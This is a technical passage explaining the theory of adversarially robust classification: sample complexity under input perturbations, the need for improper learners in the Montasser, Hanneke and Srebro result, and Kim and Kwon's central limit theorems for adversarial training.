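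A natural classifier uses the average of yx over the training examples as its weights w. Suppose d = 10,000, every θᵢ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. With a single training example, the score for the correct label, y(w·x), averages about 10,000 on new data with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so errors are very rare. But each weight is mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4.1. An adversary with ε = 0.5 can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 20,300, which is enough to fool the classifier almost every time.

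More examples reduce the noise in the weights. With ten examples, the average size of a weight falls to about 1.5, the adversary can lower the score by only about 7,500, and the error rate under attack is about 0.4%. In general, when one example is enough for ordinary learning, robust learning needs on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer than that, every algorithm has an error rate under attack close to ½.

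The number of training examples needed depends on the structure of the data as well as the number of features. If every feature is 1 or −1 before the attack, and the adversary can shift each by less than 1, the learner can round them back to their original values. A classifier that rounds first needs only one example, while a linear classifier, which can't round, may still need many. Schmidt and colleagues think this helps explain why robust accuracy carries over well from training to test data on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

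Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into ordinary errors and a measure of how often an attack changes the prediction. Estimating the second part requires no labels, which is consistent with the improvement that Rice and colleagues got from additional images. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that more data can reduce a robust model's accuracy on unaltered data.

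### When the learner has to combine models

Sometimes no amount of data is enough to learn against an adversary if the learner must choose a single model from its original set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* for a set of classifiers whose VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way, is at most 1. Such a set is very easy to learn from without an adversary.

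A finite version of their construction has 300 points, far enough apart that the adversary can't move two of them to the same place. All the points have the label 1, and every classifier labels all of them correctly. But near exactly 100 of the points, each classifier has a flaw, which is a position where it outputs −1. No two classifiers share a flaw, and for every choice of 100 points, some classifier has its flaws near those points.

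Suppose the data are spread evenly over 200 of the points, and one classifier has all its flaws near the other 100, so it makes no errors under attack. A learner that draws 100 examples will see about 79 different points and can find a classifier with no flaws near any of them, which is optimal on the sample. But that classifier's 100 flaws must then lie near the 221 unseen points, and the sample contains no information about which of those occur in the data. If the learner chooses among such classifiers at random, about 55 flaws will fall near points that do occur, giving an error rate under attack of about 27%. Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many sets of this kind into one on which every such learner fails at every sample size.

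In the finite example, at most one classifier is wrong at any position, so a majority vote of any three is always right. The general theorem covers every set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension. The learner trains classifiers on small subsets of the sample and combines them so that the majority is right about every allowed perturbation of every training example. The vote also works on new data because a small number of examples determines it. The number of examples the learner needs may grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

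For deep networks, the construction is more a warning about theory than a guide to practice, because its flaws are isolated points placed by design and a larger network can already represent a vote among smaller ones. But a larger set of networks also contains more models that fit the sample and fail on other data, so the choice among them still matters.

### What happens as the sample grows

In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Kim and Kwon study the limit of large samples. Their learner can use any classifier, including one that outputs probabilities, so the results concern the game and not a particular network. They begin with an example where a tiny change in the data makes the game's value jump.

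Three equally common classes lie at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, and the adversary can move each point by at most 1. It moves all three to (0, 0), where the learner can only guess, so the lowest possible error rate is ⅔. If the third class lies at (−1 − 1/n, 0) instead, the adversary can no longer make it coincide with either of the others. The learner then always recognizes the third class and guesses only between the other two. The lowest possible error rate is therefore ⅓ for every n, even though the data converge to the original three points as n grows.

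The optimal classifiers don't converge either. At (0, 0), they must give the third class a probability of zero for every n, but ⅓ for the limiting distribution. This example rules out a general theorem that relies only on the sample distribution being close to the true one. However, it moves the data deliberately, whereas a random sample from the original distribution would contain the exact points, and its value would approach ⅔.

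The jump comes from the hard limit on the adversary. Kim and Kwon replace it with a price that rises smoothly with distance, such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1, which approaches the hard limit as p grows. Moving slightly further then costs only slightly more. Under this assumption, and if the solution of a related optimization problem is unique, they prove a central limit theorem for the game's value V_S on a random sample:

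√n · (V_S − E[V_S]) approaches a bell curve centred at zero.

The value therefore varies between samples by an amount of order 1/√n. The theorem centres the curve on the average sample value E[V_S], not on the population value V_D. For any fixed classifier, the robust loss on the sample equals the population robust loss on average, but the learner picks the classifier with the lowest robust loss on the sample, so E[V_S] is at most V_D. A second theorem centres the curve on V_D, but only for a game where random noise blurs the data. For two classes, Kim and Kwon also prove the uniqueness that these theorems need, under conditions on the shape of the data.

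Kim and Kwon also show that, as the sample grows, some subsequence of the equilibria, each made up of an optimal classifier and an optimal attack, converges to an equilibrium for the data distribution. With n examples and d ≥ 3 features, the learner's expected excess loss under attack is at most of order n^(−1/d). Halving this bound takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 1,024 times as many for ten features and about 10⁹²⁵ times as many for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 image. The rate improves if the data fill fewer dimensions than they have features, as images probably do. Kim and Kwon leave neural networks and losses such as cross-entropy to future work.
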